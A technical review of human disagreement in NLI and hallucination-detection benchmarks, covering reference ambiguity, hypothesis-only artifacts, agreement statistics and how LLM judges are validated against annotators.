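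| E N N E N | neutral | 3–2, not supported |
| E E N N C | none | 3–2, not supported |

Merging neutral and contradiction into "not supported" never overturns a gold label, because any label with at least three of the five votes still has a majority afterwards. Roughly 2% of pairs have no gold label because their votes split two, two and one. Entailment has at most two votes in such a split, so all of these pairs become "not supported".

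By the earlier estimate for SNLI, merging neutral and contradiction removes about 8 in every 20 disagreements, and 10 of the 12 that remain are between entailment and neutral. The amount of knowledge a reader may use makes the most difference to that choice, so a vague rule about knowledge affects the decision a checker has to make.

The two merged labels are not equally common. When Bowman and colleagues merged the labels into two for an early test, a system that always answered "nonentailment" was right 66% of the time, so 80% accuracy on the merged labels is less impressive than it sounds.

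Merging neutral and contradiction also hides how serious an error is. A summary that reverses a medical finding and one that adds a harmless detail get the same verdict. *Verifiable by Construction* keeps "contradicted" as a separate verdict and adds "partially supported" for claims that go further than the quotation. SNLI and MNLI have no partial label, so a hypothesis with one supported detail and one invented detail is labeled neutral.

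### One boat or two?

Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they are about the same event, but the label is neutral if they are about two boats. Reference determinacy is the assumption that the premise and hypothesis are about the same people, things and events.

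Neither assuming that both sentences describe the same event nor dropping that assumption works well for every pair. Only sweeping statements can contradict each other without the assumption. If the sentences must describe the same event, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event can't be both. Entailment can also depend on the assumption. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

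SNLI's photo captions encourage people to assume that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues say this greatly reduces the problem but doesn't completely solve it. All five annotators chose contradiction for the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road." Chen and colleagues point out that the label would probably be neutral if the sentences came from different places, since nothing would connect the race car with the man.

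Telling annotators to imagine one picture doesn't settle how far the assumption extends. Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, gave that instruction to 12 graduate students labelling pairs from SICK. In one pair, the premise was about two sumo wrestlers fighting and the hypothesis was about a man riding a water toy. An annotator chose contradiction because "the subjects and activities are completely different". The researchers had wanted neutral, because the premise gives no information about the man. For another pair, about a girl having a tattoo removed from her hand and a girl getting one, two annotators chose contradiction. The third chose neutral because both could happen at once.

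Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, show how much the assumption affects SNLI. They paired premises and hypotheses at random and checked 50 of the new pairs by hand. Unrelated sentences should be neutral, and neutral was the correct label for all 50 pairs in MNLI but for only 70% in SNLI. In SNLI, a man at a chalkboard and a person hiking with a big bag count as a contradiction because annotators are expected to treat them as the same person.

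The assumption is usually safe when a checker compares a summary with its whole source, because the summary is about the source. It is less safe when a search engine supplies the source, or when the checker splits a long article into sentences about different people. Splitting can also cause the opposite error, where the checker fails to recognize that a sentence and a claim are about the same thing. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), an NLI model trained partly on SNLI and MNLI compared the sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998" with a claim that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The model labeled the pair neutral, because only the previous sentence made clear what "it" was.

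### The RefNLI test

Chen and colleagues built a dataset, RefNLI, to test what models do when the two sentences may be about different things. They took claims from the fact-checking datasets FEVER and VitaminC and used a keyword search to find ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. A RoBERTa classifier trained on several NLI datasets then compared each claim with every sentence in its passages. The researchers kept the pairs that the classifier labelled entailment or contradiction, unless the sentence came from the correct Wikipedia page for the claim. They labelled a random sample of 1,143 of these pairs themselves.

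The researchers found 905 neutral pairs, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments. The other 135 were ambiguous, meaning that the label depended on what an unclear word referred to. For example, one claim is that Sabbir Khan made a directorial debut in 2001, and the Wikipedia sentence begins "In 2009 he made his directorial debut". If "he" is Khan, the sentence contradicts the claim; otherwise it is irrelevant. Three of the researchers labelled 102 claims separately, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.83.

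The classifier was wrong on all 905 neutral pairs, and therefore on at least 79% of the sample. For example, it treated a sentence about possible deposits of rare-earth elements as contradicting the claim that Wales has a region rich in coal.

Chen and colleagues then trained another model, T5-large, on different NLI datasets and tested it on RefNLI. They also prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general language model from 2023, with eight examples. A model's precision on a label is the share of its predictions of that label that are correct.

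| Model | Contradiction precision | Entailment precision | Supported pairs accepted, of 37 | Unsupported pairs accepted, of 971 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on SNLI | 8.4% | 50.8% | 33 | 32 |
| T5, trained on MNLI | 10.9% | 62.8% | 32 | 19 |
| T5, trained on ANLI | 19.0% | 38.8% | 31 | 49 |
| T5, trained on five datasets | 15.8% | 25.8% | 33 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 36.8% | 56.6% | 30 | 23 |

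The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall (the share of pairs with a given label that the model finds). Those figures match a total of 1,008 pairs, so they must exclude the 135 ambiguous pairs, although the paper describes testing on all examples.

When the MNLI-trained model predicted a contradiction, it was wrong about nine times in ten. Gemini was wrong less often, but it found only 59% of the real contradictions, compared with 94% for the models trained on SNLI or MNLI. A fact-checking service that relied on any of these models would use irrelevant evidence to tell users that many claims were false.

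Every pair is in RefNLI because an NLI classifier had predicted entailment or contradiction for it, usually wrongly, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary text. Neutral pairs make up 90% of those scored, which lowers precision further. The comparison also favours Gemini, because the classifier that misclassified most of these pairs was trained in much the same way as the T5 models.

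A support check can merge neutral and contradiction, because both mean "not supported", so a false contradiction on a neutral pair doesn't matter. The MNLI-trained model made 506 false predictions of contradiction, but it accepted only 19 of the 971 unsupported pairs, or 2%. The SNLI-trained model accepted 3%. By this measure, T5 trained on MNLI did about as well as Gemini. But the unsupported pairs in RefNLI may be easy to reject. The classifier that selected the pairs had predicted contradiction much more often than entailment on irrelevant pages, so the sample probably contains few sentences that look supported but aren't.

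### Can better training data help?

Chen and colleagues also tried removing training examples that might depend on reference determinacy. They dropped entailments and contradictions whose two sentences shared few words, on the theory that only this assumption connected them. When they retrained the model that had used all five datasets, its contradiction precision rose from 15.8% to 20.3%, but its contradiction recall fell from 92.4% to 84.9%. The share of neutral pairs it recognised rose from 54% to 69%.

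The size of the improvement on entailment is uncertain. The table for this experiment gives the precision before filtering as 15.76%, but the main table gives 25.78% for the same model. The lower figure matches the one for contradiction, so it is probably a copying error. If so, precision rose from 25.78% to 32.3% instead of doubling. The entailment recall after filtering, 84.85%, also matches the one for contradiction, and no whole number of correct answers out of 37 gives that percentage.

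### Does unclear reference explain disagreement?

Chen and colleagues argue that unclear reference is one reason annotators disagree. They examined 500 SNLI pairs and 500 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per pair, and judged the reference ambiguous in 47% of the SNLI pairs and 46% of the MNLI pairs. They also calculated the correlation between the number of votes for one label and the number for another. They treat a correlation near −1 as a sign that people distinguish the two labels well, and a higher one as a sign that people confuse them.

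| | Neutral and contradiction | Neutral and entailment |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, clear reference | −0.23 | −0.74 |
| SNLI, ambiguous reference | −0.61 | −0.36 |
| MNLI, clear reference | −0.03 | −0.64 |
| MNLI, ambiguous reference | −0.25 | −0.52 |

According to the paper's text, when the reference is clear, people are better at distinguishing contradiction from neutral but worse at distinguishing entailment from neutral. The numbers show the opposite in both cases. The rows for clear and ambiguous reference may have been swapped, or the text may be wrong.

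Correlation is also a poor measure of confusion here, because the votes for the three labels always add up to 100. For example, if one pair gets 90 votes for entailment and 10 for neutral, and another gets 10 for entailment, 80 for neutral and 10 for contradiction, the votes for neutral and contradiction rise together. Their correlation is 1, even though there is little confusion between these two labels on either pair. Comparing the entropy of the clear and ambiguous pairs would be a more direct test.

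The idea is plausible, since the boats show how one pair can have two reasonable labels. But the table doesn't establish how much disagreement the idea explains. Jiang and de Marneffe listed unclear reference as a likely cause in only 75 of their 450 MNLI pairs, so it may not be why annotators disagree on many of the pairs that Chen and colleagues call ambiguous.

### Getting the label without the premise

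Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that many labels in these datasets can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis got about 67% of SNLI's labels right and 53% of MNLI's, where guessing would get about a third. A system would score the same if it always labelled half of SNLI's examples correctly, or about three in ten of MNLI's, and guessed the rest.

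The clues come from how workers wrote the sentences. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted these clues in a third of SNLI's training data. They found that 93% of hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 84% of those containing "sleeping". Captions mostly describe people doing things, so saying that the people are sleeping is an easy way to write a false sentence. 94% of hypotheses containing "vacation" were neutral, because the word adds a purpose that the caption doesn't mention.

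A checker that learned these clues could reject "Nobody was hurt" because of its wording, whatever the source said. High accuracy on SNLI or MNLI can't rule this out, because the test sets contain the same clues as the training sets. But their presence doesn't prove that a model ignores the premise when it has one.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the premise. They took SNLI pairs that simple models had labelled correctly, mostly from clues in the hypothesis, and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. In one pair, they changed the premise from a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara. This changed the label for the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert from contradiction to entailment. A RoBERTa model trained on SNLI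 got about 73% of the 300 edited pairs right, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set, so it was clearly using the premise.

The model did worst when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, the change that matters most for a consistency check. It was right only 42% of the time on these pairs, against 76% to 90% for the other changes. Each figure is based on 50 pairs, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

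Elazar and colleagues took MNLI pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with a random one, so the correct label became neutral. The 12 trained models they tested changed their predictions only 47% to 82% of the time. The models may use the premise when it is relevant and otherwise rely on the hypothesis, which would fit both studies. Adding randomly paired examples to the training data raised one model's score from 71.5% to 99.7% without lowering its accuracy on MNLI.

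The clues are stronger when language models write the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Classifiers given only the hypothesis scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports scores of 21% to 29% without the premise. But its test used general language models, and a classifier trained on its hypotheses might detect clues that they missed.

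### Judging from memory

Large language models can also judge a claim without using the source if they have memorized whether it is true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, replaced premises so that they no longer supported their hypotheses. "George Bush resided in Texas", for instance, doesn't entail that Bush is a politician from Texas. Three models were about twice as likely to wrongly predict entailment when they classified the hypothesis as true without a premise.

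More recent work finds related problems. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested automatic judges that compared answers with a reference answer the researchers had changed. The judges were much less reliable when the new reference conflicted with what they had learned, but almost as accurate as before when it agreed. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o also leaned towards its own knowledge when judging answers, and suggests that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 may also have this problem.

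For a strict consistency check, this is the same error as accepting the year of Schlafly's death because it is correct. A test can't reveal the error if every claim is either true and supported or false and unsupported, because the model would give the same answer from memory as from the source. The test needs true claims that the source doesn't support, or sources that conflict with what the model has learned.

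## How much do people disagree about whether generated text is supported?

In three recent studies, two people who checked the same generated text for errors agreed on roughly 84% to 90% of their yes-or-no verdicts, close to the 88% for SNLI after merging neutral and contradiction. Agreement seems to be lower when the source is long. Most benchmarks of machine-written text have only one to three labels per item, so readers can rarely tell a labeling mistake from a real difference of opinion.

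### How benchmarks collect their labels

The least labour-intensive approach has one person label everything and a second person check part of the work. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had one annotator label 900 answers from language models as hallucinated or not. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271. The researchers did not resolve the other 29 and used the first annotator's labels for all 900 answers. Annotators judged factual correctness rather than support from a source, so they could search the web when the short reference answer didn't settle a claim. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris, founded in 1887" counts as a hallucination because the date is false. A true detail missing from the reference answer does not count as one.

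In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had two or three people mark every suspicious phrase in each of 660 machine-written summaries. Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in detecting hallucinations. They worked alone, then discussed their differences, but could keep their original label if confident. Agreement was sometimes no better than chance before the discussion and rose a good deal afterwards.

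Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, collected more labels for difficult items. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains answers that language models gave after reading material supplied with the question. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence of an answer. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two people labelled it. For the rest, the researchers removed the least reliable annotators and had three people label every item.

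Adding votes only after a disagreement saves effort, but nobody rechecks cases where the first two annotators agree. After training, a single TRIVIA+ annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes on a yes-or-no question were independent, two who agreed would be right 92% of the time (0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²)). The gap suggests that annotators tend to make the same mistakes, which this procedure can't catch.

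Five votes per item are rare outside NLI. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues collected them in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (2021) for claims that people had rewritten from search questions. Two annotators compared each claim with a section of a Wikipedia article, and three more did so if the section contained evidence for or against the claim. Although people wrote these claims, checking them against a source requires the same judgement as checking generated text.

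In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people whether facts in a model's answer were consistent with the evidence in a long PDF document. They needed these labels to choose an automatic judge.

The table also includes a relabelling of summaries by Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*.

| Source | People per item | Labels | What happens to disagreements | Agreement |
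|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valjakka and colleagues | 1, with a second for 300 of 900 | hallucination or not | the first annotator's label stands | 90%, kappa 0.81 |
| Peisakhovsky and colleagues | 1, with a second for 150 | error or not | the researchers drop doubtful examples | 88%, kappa 0.73 |
| Bao and colleagues | 2 or 3 | consistent, benign, questionable, unwanted | annotators discuss them | alpha 0.58 to 0.75 |
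| Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues | 2 to 6, or 3 | supported, contradicted, not mentioned, supplementary | the majority decides | kappa 0.46 |
| Feng and colleagues | several | consistent or not | the majority decides | 92% match the majority, alpha 0.61 |
| Thorne and colleagues | 2, or 5 if there is evidence | supported, refuted, neutral | a statistical model weighs the votes by each annotator's reliability | kappa 0.36 |

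### Errors in summaries marked as consistent

Peisakhovsky and colleagues wanted to test whether language models can point out every error in a summary. They started with 1,150 summaries labelled inconsistent and 500 labelled consistent from DeFacto, a 2023 dataset in which annotators had explained what was wrong with inconsistent summaries. They then noticed that the explanations often left errors out.

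To find the missing errors, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to list as many as it could. The prompt stated that the summary was inconsistent, which could lead the model to suggest errors even in a sound one. The researchers then reviewed the suggestions, with one person per summary, and found inconsistencies in 128 of the 500 summaries labelled consistent.

The reviewers removed 181 examples from the whole set because they could not decide about some suggestions. The final benchmark has 284 consistent summaries, which implies that 88 of the removed examples came from the original 500. The review therefore confirmed DeFacto's verdict for 57% of the "consistent" summaries, overturned it for 26% and left it in doubt for 18%.

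DeFacto's annotators may have overlooked many of these errors and might have agreed at once if someone had pointed them out, so the 26% is not a rate of disagreement. The reviewers worked from a list of suggestions, which makes errors easier to find but could also make a weak objection seem convincing.

To check the reviewing, two people independently judged GPT-4o's suggestions for 150 examples. Their raw agreement was 0.88 and their kappa 0.73. These figures measure whether people agree that a proposed error is real, not whether they would find the same errors when reading a summary without help. Some decisions were also easy, because a suggestion counted as valid if it matched an error already in the data.

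### How 92% agreement can go with an alpha of 0.61

In DocScope, 91.8% of the labels for facts match the majority, but Krippendorff's alpha is only 0.61. Matching the majority is a generous measure of agreement. If three people label a fact and split two to one, 67% of the labels match the majority, but only one of the three pairs of people agrees.

An average of 91.8% means that people split two to one on about 25% of the facts, since each split fact scores two thirds instead of one. Two of the three pairs of people disagree on each of those facts, so pairs agree 83.6% of the time overall.

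Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance. If 70% of the labels are "consistent" and 30% are not, two people labelling at random at those rates agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Alpha is then (0.836 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.61. This calculation assumes three annotators and a 70–30 mix, but it shows that the two published figures are compatible.

The mix of labels has a large effect. In each row below, pairings of annotators agree 83.6% of the time.

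| Mix of the two labels | Agreement by chance | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 70–30 | 58% | 0.61 |
| 80–20 | 68% | 0.49 |
| 90–10 | 82% | 0.09 |

If nine in ten texts are consistent, people can agree on most of them and still have an alpha near zero. They may agree on which texts contain errors hardly more often than they would by chance, and a consistency check is meant to find those texts.

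### Benchmarks with labels for doubtful cases

FaithBench has two labels between "consistent" and "unwanted". A "benign" hallucination is clearly missing from the source, but general knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it, so a reader would accept it. A "questionable" one is not clearly a hallucination, and people may disagree about whether it is. "Benign" corresponds roughly to Ding and colleagues' "Out-Dependent" category, for claims that need outside knowledge, and "questionable" to their "Ambiguous" category, for unclear wording.

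The table gives typical cases from FaithBench and from the examples that Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped, with some wording shortened.

| Kind of doubt | Source | Generated text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible inference | A university's students come from 90 nations, and 23% are minorities. | It has a diverse student body. | benign |
| Plausible inference | The time came for Chris Hadfield's departure from the space station. | Hadfield left the station. | dropped |
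| Vague paraphrase | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late. | The train was almost 3 hours late. | questionable |
| Vague paraphrase | The injured required hospitalization. | The accident was serious. | dropped |
| Background knowledge | President Biden visited Japan today. | Joe Biden was in Japan today. | benign |
| Background knowledge | There were 77,984 confirmed cases by 22 February 2020, in all Chinese provinces and abroad. | There were 77,984 confirmed cases of the disease. | unwanted |

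The last two outcomes are hard to reconcile. Most readers would know both that the cases were of a disease and what Biden's first name is, but the annotators called one addition acceptable and the other unwanted.

Other benchmarks treat such additions differently. Peisakhovsky and colleagues count a first name that isn't in the source as an inconsistency. TRIVIA+'s guidelines let annotators look up general terms and concepts, but not specific people, dates or events, or anything the question directly asks for. The sentence about Joe Biden could therefore count as an error in one dataset and a harmless addition in another, even if every annotator followed the instructions.

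Doubtful cases are common in FaithBench. On average across its ten summarisers, all from 2024 or earlier, about 10% of summaries have "questionable" as their most serious label and another 10% have "benign". For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49% of summaries contain a hallucination if only unwanted ones count, and 84% do if questionable and benign ones count too. The benchmark contains only summaries of articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed, so these shares would probably be lower in ordinary text.

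Annotators can use the extra labels to record doubt, but they disagree about when to do so. FaithBench's alpha is 0.75 for the labels "consistent" and "unwanted" alone. It falls to 0.68 when benign cases count as consistent, and to 0.58 when "questionable" becomes a third category. Bao and colleagues say the drop justifies the new labels because it shows how subjective borderline cases are. It could equally mean that the definitions are too loose to apply reliably. They acknowledge that the categories need more work.

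Thorne and colleagues' dataset has no label for doubt, but split votes among annotators can indicate it. Evidence can conflict within a section. Both supporting and refuting sentences appeared in 11% of the sections that supported a claim and 23% of those that refuted one. Different sections can also conflict with each other. For example, the claim that the drinking age is 18 is true of the UK and false of the US. In 2021, the researchers still reduced the votes to one label and discarded the 5% of labels that were least certain under their statistical model. Ding and colleagues list the later version, AmbiFC, among the benchmarks that account for ambiguous wording.

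Researchers have also looked for doubtful cases by checking where several automatic judges disagree with the human label. According to Ding and colleagues, one such method from 2025 can't distinguish an ambiguous item from one that a person labelled wrongly.

### Why the kappas are not comparable

In DocScope, agreement varied widely by task. Alpha was 0.89 when people decided whether a model's final answer matched the correct one, 0.61 when they checked individual facts, and 0.53 when they judged whether a marked area of a page covered the evidence. The last task also had three labels instead of two. Comparing two short answers is easier than checking facts, and nothing suggests that the annotators were less careful with the facts.

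Agreement is highest on tasks that give annotators a lot of help. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two people compared models' answers with verified answers and supporting evidence, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) inserted errors into generated texts and showed annotators the original beside the edited version. Their average kappa was 0.83, but when a model makes an error by itself, annotators have no correct copy to compare it with.

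Long sources make the task harder. TRIVIA+'s sources average 9,300 characters and reach 94,000, which probably contributes to its kappa of 0.46. Thorne and colleagues found a kappa of 0.52 for the introductions of Wikipedia articles but only 0.36 for all sections together. They explain that relevant information is sparser after the introduction, so it is harder to find.

Agreement also depends on which items are chosen, even when the labels are the same. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) presents AmbiEnt, an NLI dataset built around ambiguous sentences. Four people labelled 50 of its examples, and kappa was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and 0.44 for neutral. All three figures are lower than SNLI's. The researchers had deliberately collected sentences with more than one reading, so the lower figures don't mean that AmbiEnt's annotators were worse.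 Removing doubtful examples, as Peisakhovsky and colleagues did, raises the agreement one would measure on the rest.

A benchmark's unit of text matters too. TRIVIA+ labels each sentence and then gives the whole answer the strictest of those labels. If annotators wrongly reject 5% of supported sentences and these mistakes are independent, a fully supported answer of five sentences has a 23% chance of being labeled unfaithful. FaithBench uses a similar rule for phrases within a summary, so a dispute about one phrase can become a dispute about the whole summary.

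### Do people split as they do on SNLI and MNLI?

The raw share of conflicting verdicts is easier to compare than kappa, although it also depends on the mix of labels. It is 12% in SNLI once neutral and contradiction are merged, 12% for GPT-4o's suggested errors in the DeFacto summaries, 10% for the answers that Valjakka and colleagues labelled, and about 16% for DocScope's facts if three people labelled each one. The share is highest in TRIVIA+ if its kappa describes the final yes-or-no labels, 35% of which are "unfaithful". In that case, two annotators differ on about a quarter of the answers.

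In both SNLI and the Wikipedia sections that Thorne and colleagues studied, people most often disagree about whether the evidence supports a claim or just doesn't contradict it. Thorne and colleagues counted disagreements in about 37,000 cases, of which 54% were between supported and neutral, 29% between refuted and neutral, and 17% between supported and refuted. The shares for SNLI are about 50%, 40% and 10%. The match is only approximate because neutral is by far the most common label for the Wikipedia sections, while SNLI's three labels are about equally common.

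Few of these disputes arise because annotators ignored the instructions. Thorne and colleagues reviewed about 12,500 of the annotation tasks and found that annotators had broken the guidelines in 3.2% of them. The doubtful cases in generated text also resemble those that Jiang and de Marneffe found in MNLI. Inferring that Hadfield left the space station is the same kind of leap as taking Sir James's nod for agreement, and a word like "serious" is as vague in a summary as in any other text.

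It is less clear whether disagreement is concentrated in certain items, as it is in SNLI and MNLI. When only two people label an item, a disagreement looks the same whether nearly everyone would side with one of them or people would be evenly divided. Five votes can at least distinguish a 4–1 split from a 3–2 split.

Oversights probably cause more of the disagreement about generated text than of the disagreement in MNLI. MNLI's premises are short, so an annotator can hardly miss the relevant part. Someone checking a summary against a long article can miss an invented detail and call the summary supported, or miss the passage that supports it and call it unsupported. FaithBench's annotators agreed much more after talking to one another, and Bao and colleagues note that even experienced annotators had missed hallucinations. Pointing to the right passage can resolve these disagreements, but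 not disagreements about wording, such as whether 2 hours 45 minutes is "almost 3 hours".

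## What do the five labels show about automatic judges?

An automatic judge is a general language model prompted to label text in place of a person. It can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other and still get clear cases wrong. In a 2024 test on MNLI, Claude 3 Sonnet's overall agreement score was slightly higher than the annotators' own. But on pairs where all five annotators chose the same label, Claude chose a different one 11% of the time, while a new annotator would probably have done so about 7% of the time.

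### The usual test

Researchers usually accept a judge if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models this way. Three annotators and each model scored 1,994 answers as right, partly right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.80. Han and colleagues called 23 models "human-like" because their agreement with people was within the normal human range, and four "super-consistent" because theirs was above it.

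This test is easier to pass when people agree less. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two annotators sorted 100 statements by type, and the kappa between them was only 0.45. GPT-5.1's kappas with the two annotators were 0.45 and 0.68, and the paper concludes that the model is within the range of human variation. A model could meet that standard and still disagree with both annotators on many statements.

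### Sorting pairs by how the votes split

Elangovan and colleagues used SNLI and MNLI as examples of consistency checking. They had Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Large v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all released in 2024, label each pair 20 times, and took each model's most common label as its answer. They took the prompt from earlier work with GPT-4 and did not tune it for each model, so they warn against using the results to rank the models.

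They then sorted the pairs by how the five human votes had split. The table gives the results for Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Pairs | Share of dataset | Alpha between people | Alpha between human and Claude majorities | Claude matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched, all | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| MNLI, unanimous | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| MNLI, 4–1 | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
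| MNLI, closer votes | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |
| SNLI, all | 100% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 76% |
| SNLI, unanimous | 55% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 80% |

Claude seems to do as well as people over all MNLI pairs, but much better than people on the pairs where they disagree with each other and worse on the pairs where they agree. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the disputed pairs create an illusion that the model approximates the majority. They also drew random subsets of MNLI with different shares of unanimous pairs, and all three models fell further behind people as that share increased.

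The same pattern appears in judgements of generated text. In QAGS, a dataset on the factual consistency of summaries, three people answered yes or no for each of 953 items. Llama 3 70B's agreement with the majority had an alpha of 0.70, while the people's agreement with each other had an alpha of 0.49. On unanimous items, the model's alpha was 0.84 and the people's was 1.00. On items that split two to one, the model's was 0.48 and the people's was −0.34.

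Sampling 20 labels from each model added little information. Claude's labels for the same MNLI pair agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.96), so its majority label was nearly always the one it would have given if asked once, and asking again rarely corrected an error.

### Why a coin toss can seem to beat people

Suppose three annotators label a sentence pair entailment and two label it neutral. Only four of the ten possible pairings of annotators agree, or 40%. An automatic judge that chooses between those two labels at random, with equal odds, matches the majority label 50% of the time, so it seems to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

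This comparison measures the judge against the majority label but the annotators against one another. Three of the five annotators chose the majority label, so when they are measured against it, as the judge is, they score 60%, higher than the coin.

Choosing pairs because people disagreed on them also lowers the human score. Suppose that, for one pair, 60% of all readers would choose entailment and 40% neutral. Two readers picked at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But if we keep only the cases in which five readers split 3–2, any two of those five agree just 40% of the time on average. The judge's score isn't lowered this way, because its labels weren't used to choose the pairs.

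The alpha of −0.34 in QAGS is an extreme example. When three people split on a yes-or-no item, only one of their three pairs agrees, while guessing would make one pair in two agree. The negative alpha therefore doesn't mean that people judge summaries worse than chance.

Elangovan and colleagues show the effect with simulated data, in which two annotators and a random judge answer yes or no. Whenever the two annotators disagree, the random judge is certain to match one of them. If they disagree on enough items, the random judge seems to agree with people as well as they agree with each other. Its weakness becomes apparent only as the share of items the annotators agree on grows.

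The same arithmetic may explain some of the "super-consistent" judges. When three people split two to one, a model that sides with the majority agrees with two of them. A model that usually does this will therefore have a higher kappa than the people do, even if it is no more accurate than a careful annotator.

### How would a new annotator score?

The human score on unanimous pairs is 1.00 by construction, because all five labels match on these pairs. A sixth person probably wouldn't agree with the other five every time. The gap between 1.00 and Claude's 0.83 on MNLI therefore overstates how much worse the model is than a person.

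Elangovan and colleagues partly address this by comparing the human majority with a single annotator as well as with the model, so that both are measured against the same standard. But that annotator's vote was also used to sort the pairs, so the annotator's score on unanimous pairs is still perfect.

They also tried using a single annotator instead of the group as the reference in SummEval, a dataset in which three experts rated summaries from 1 to 5. On the summaries whose coherence divided the experts most, Mistral's alpha was 0.55 with the experts' median rating and 0.36 with one expert. The experts' alpha with one another was 0.19, so Mistral still seemed to be ahead. One would expect this if sorting the summaries by disagreement lowers the experts' score.

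A fair comparison needs a person whose vote did not help sort the pairs. The earlier mixture of pairs with 95% and 65% support gives an estimate for MNLI:

| Original vote | New annotator matches the majority (estimate) | Claude 3 Sonnet matches the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 93% | 89% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 78% |
| Closer votes | 58% | 61% |
| All pairs | 84% | 82% |

On this estimate, Claude labelled MNLI nearly as well as one more annotator would have. It was slightly worse than a person on the clearer pairs and, within the uncertainty of the estimate, no better than a person on the closest ones. As before, the mixture is not a measurement.

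The shortfall on SNLI is much larger. Nie and colleagues' pilot study suggests that a new annotator would disagree with a unanimous SNLI label about 6% of the time, while Claude did so 20% of the time. Sorting the pairs shows a real weakness on SNLI, even after allowing for the artificial human score.

### Which mistakes would affect a consistency check?

Elangovan and colleagues print six SNLI pairs that all five annotators labeled the same way but Llama 3.1 8B labeled differently. The table shows four of them, with two premises shortened.

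| Premise | Hypothesis | People | Llama | Effect on a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two women are embracing while holding to go packages. | The men are fighting outside a deli. | contradiction | neutral | none |
| Three women in dress suits walk by a building. | Three women are traveling by foot. | entailment | neutral | rejects a supported sentence |
| Two dogs are at the edge of the ocean with a wave under them, and boats are on the water in the background. | The dogs are swimming among the boats. | entailment | neutral | rejects a sentence that people accepted |
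| A child jumps into the arms of a woman in a pool. | Mother catching her son in a pool. | neutral | entailment | accepts an unsupported sentence |

The first mistake probably happened because the prompt did not mention SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. The model was told to choose contradiction if the hypothesis was "logically false" given the premise, but women can be embracing in one place while men are fighting in another.

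This could be one reason Claude did worse on SNLI than on MNLI. The published results keep all three labels separate, so they don't show how many of Claude's mistakes would remain after merging neutral and contradiction. A researcher choosing a consistency checker would need that figure and could easily calculate it from the five labels.

A unanimous label can also be wrong under a strict standard. The premise about the dogs puts the boats in the background and doesn't say that the dogs are swimming, so a strict checker could reasonably call the hypothesis unsupported.

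### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) replace the usual test with a test of whether a model would do as well as another annotator. They leave out one annotator at a time and, for each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators agree with the model and what share agree with the annotator left out. The model or annotator with the higher share does better on that item, and they can tie.

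The model wins against an annotator if the share of items on which it does better, plus an allowance for its lower cost, is higher than the annotator's share. The allowance is 10 percentage points if the annotators are crowd workers, 15 if they are skilled and 20 if they are experts. For example, a model can win against a crowd worker whose share is 8 points higher, provided there are enough items to rule out chance. The model passes the test if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

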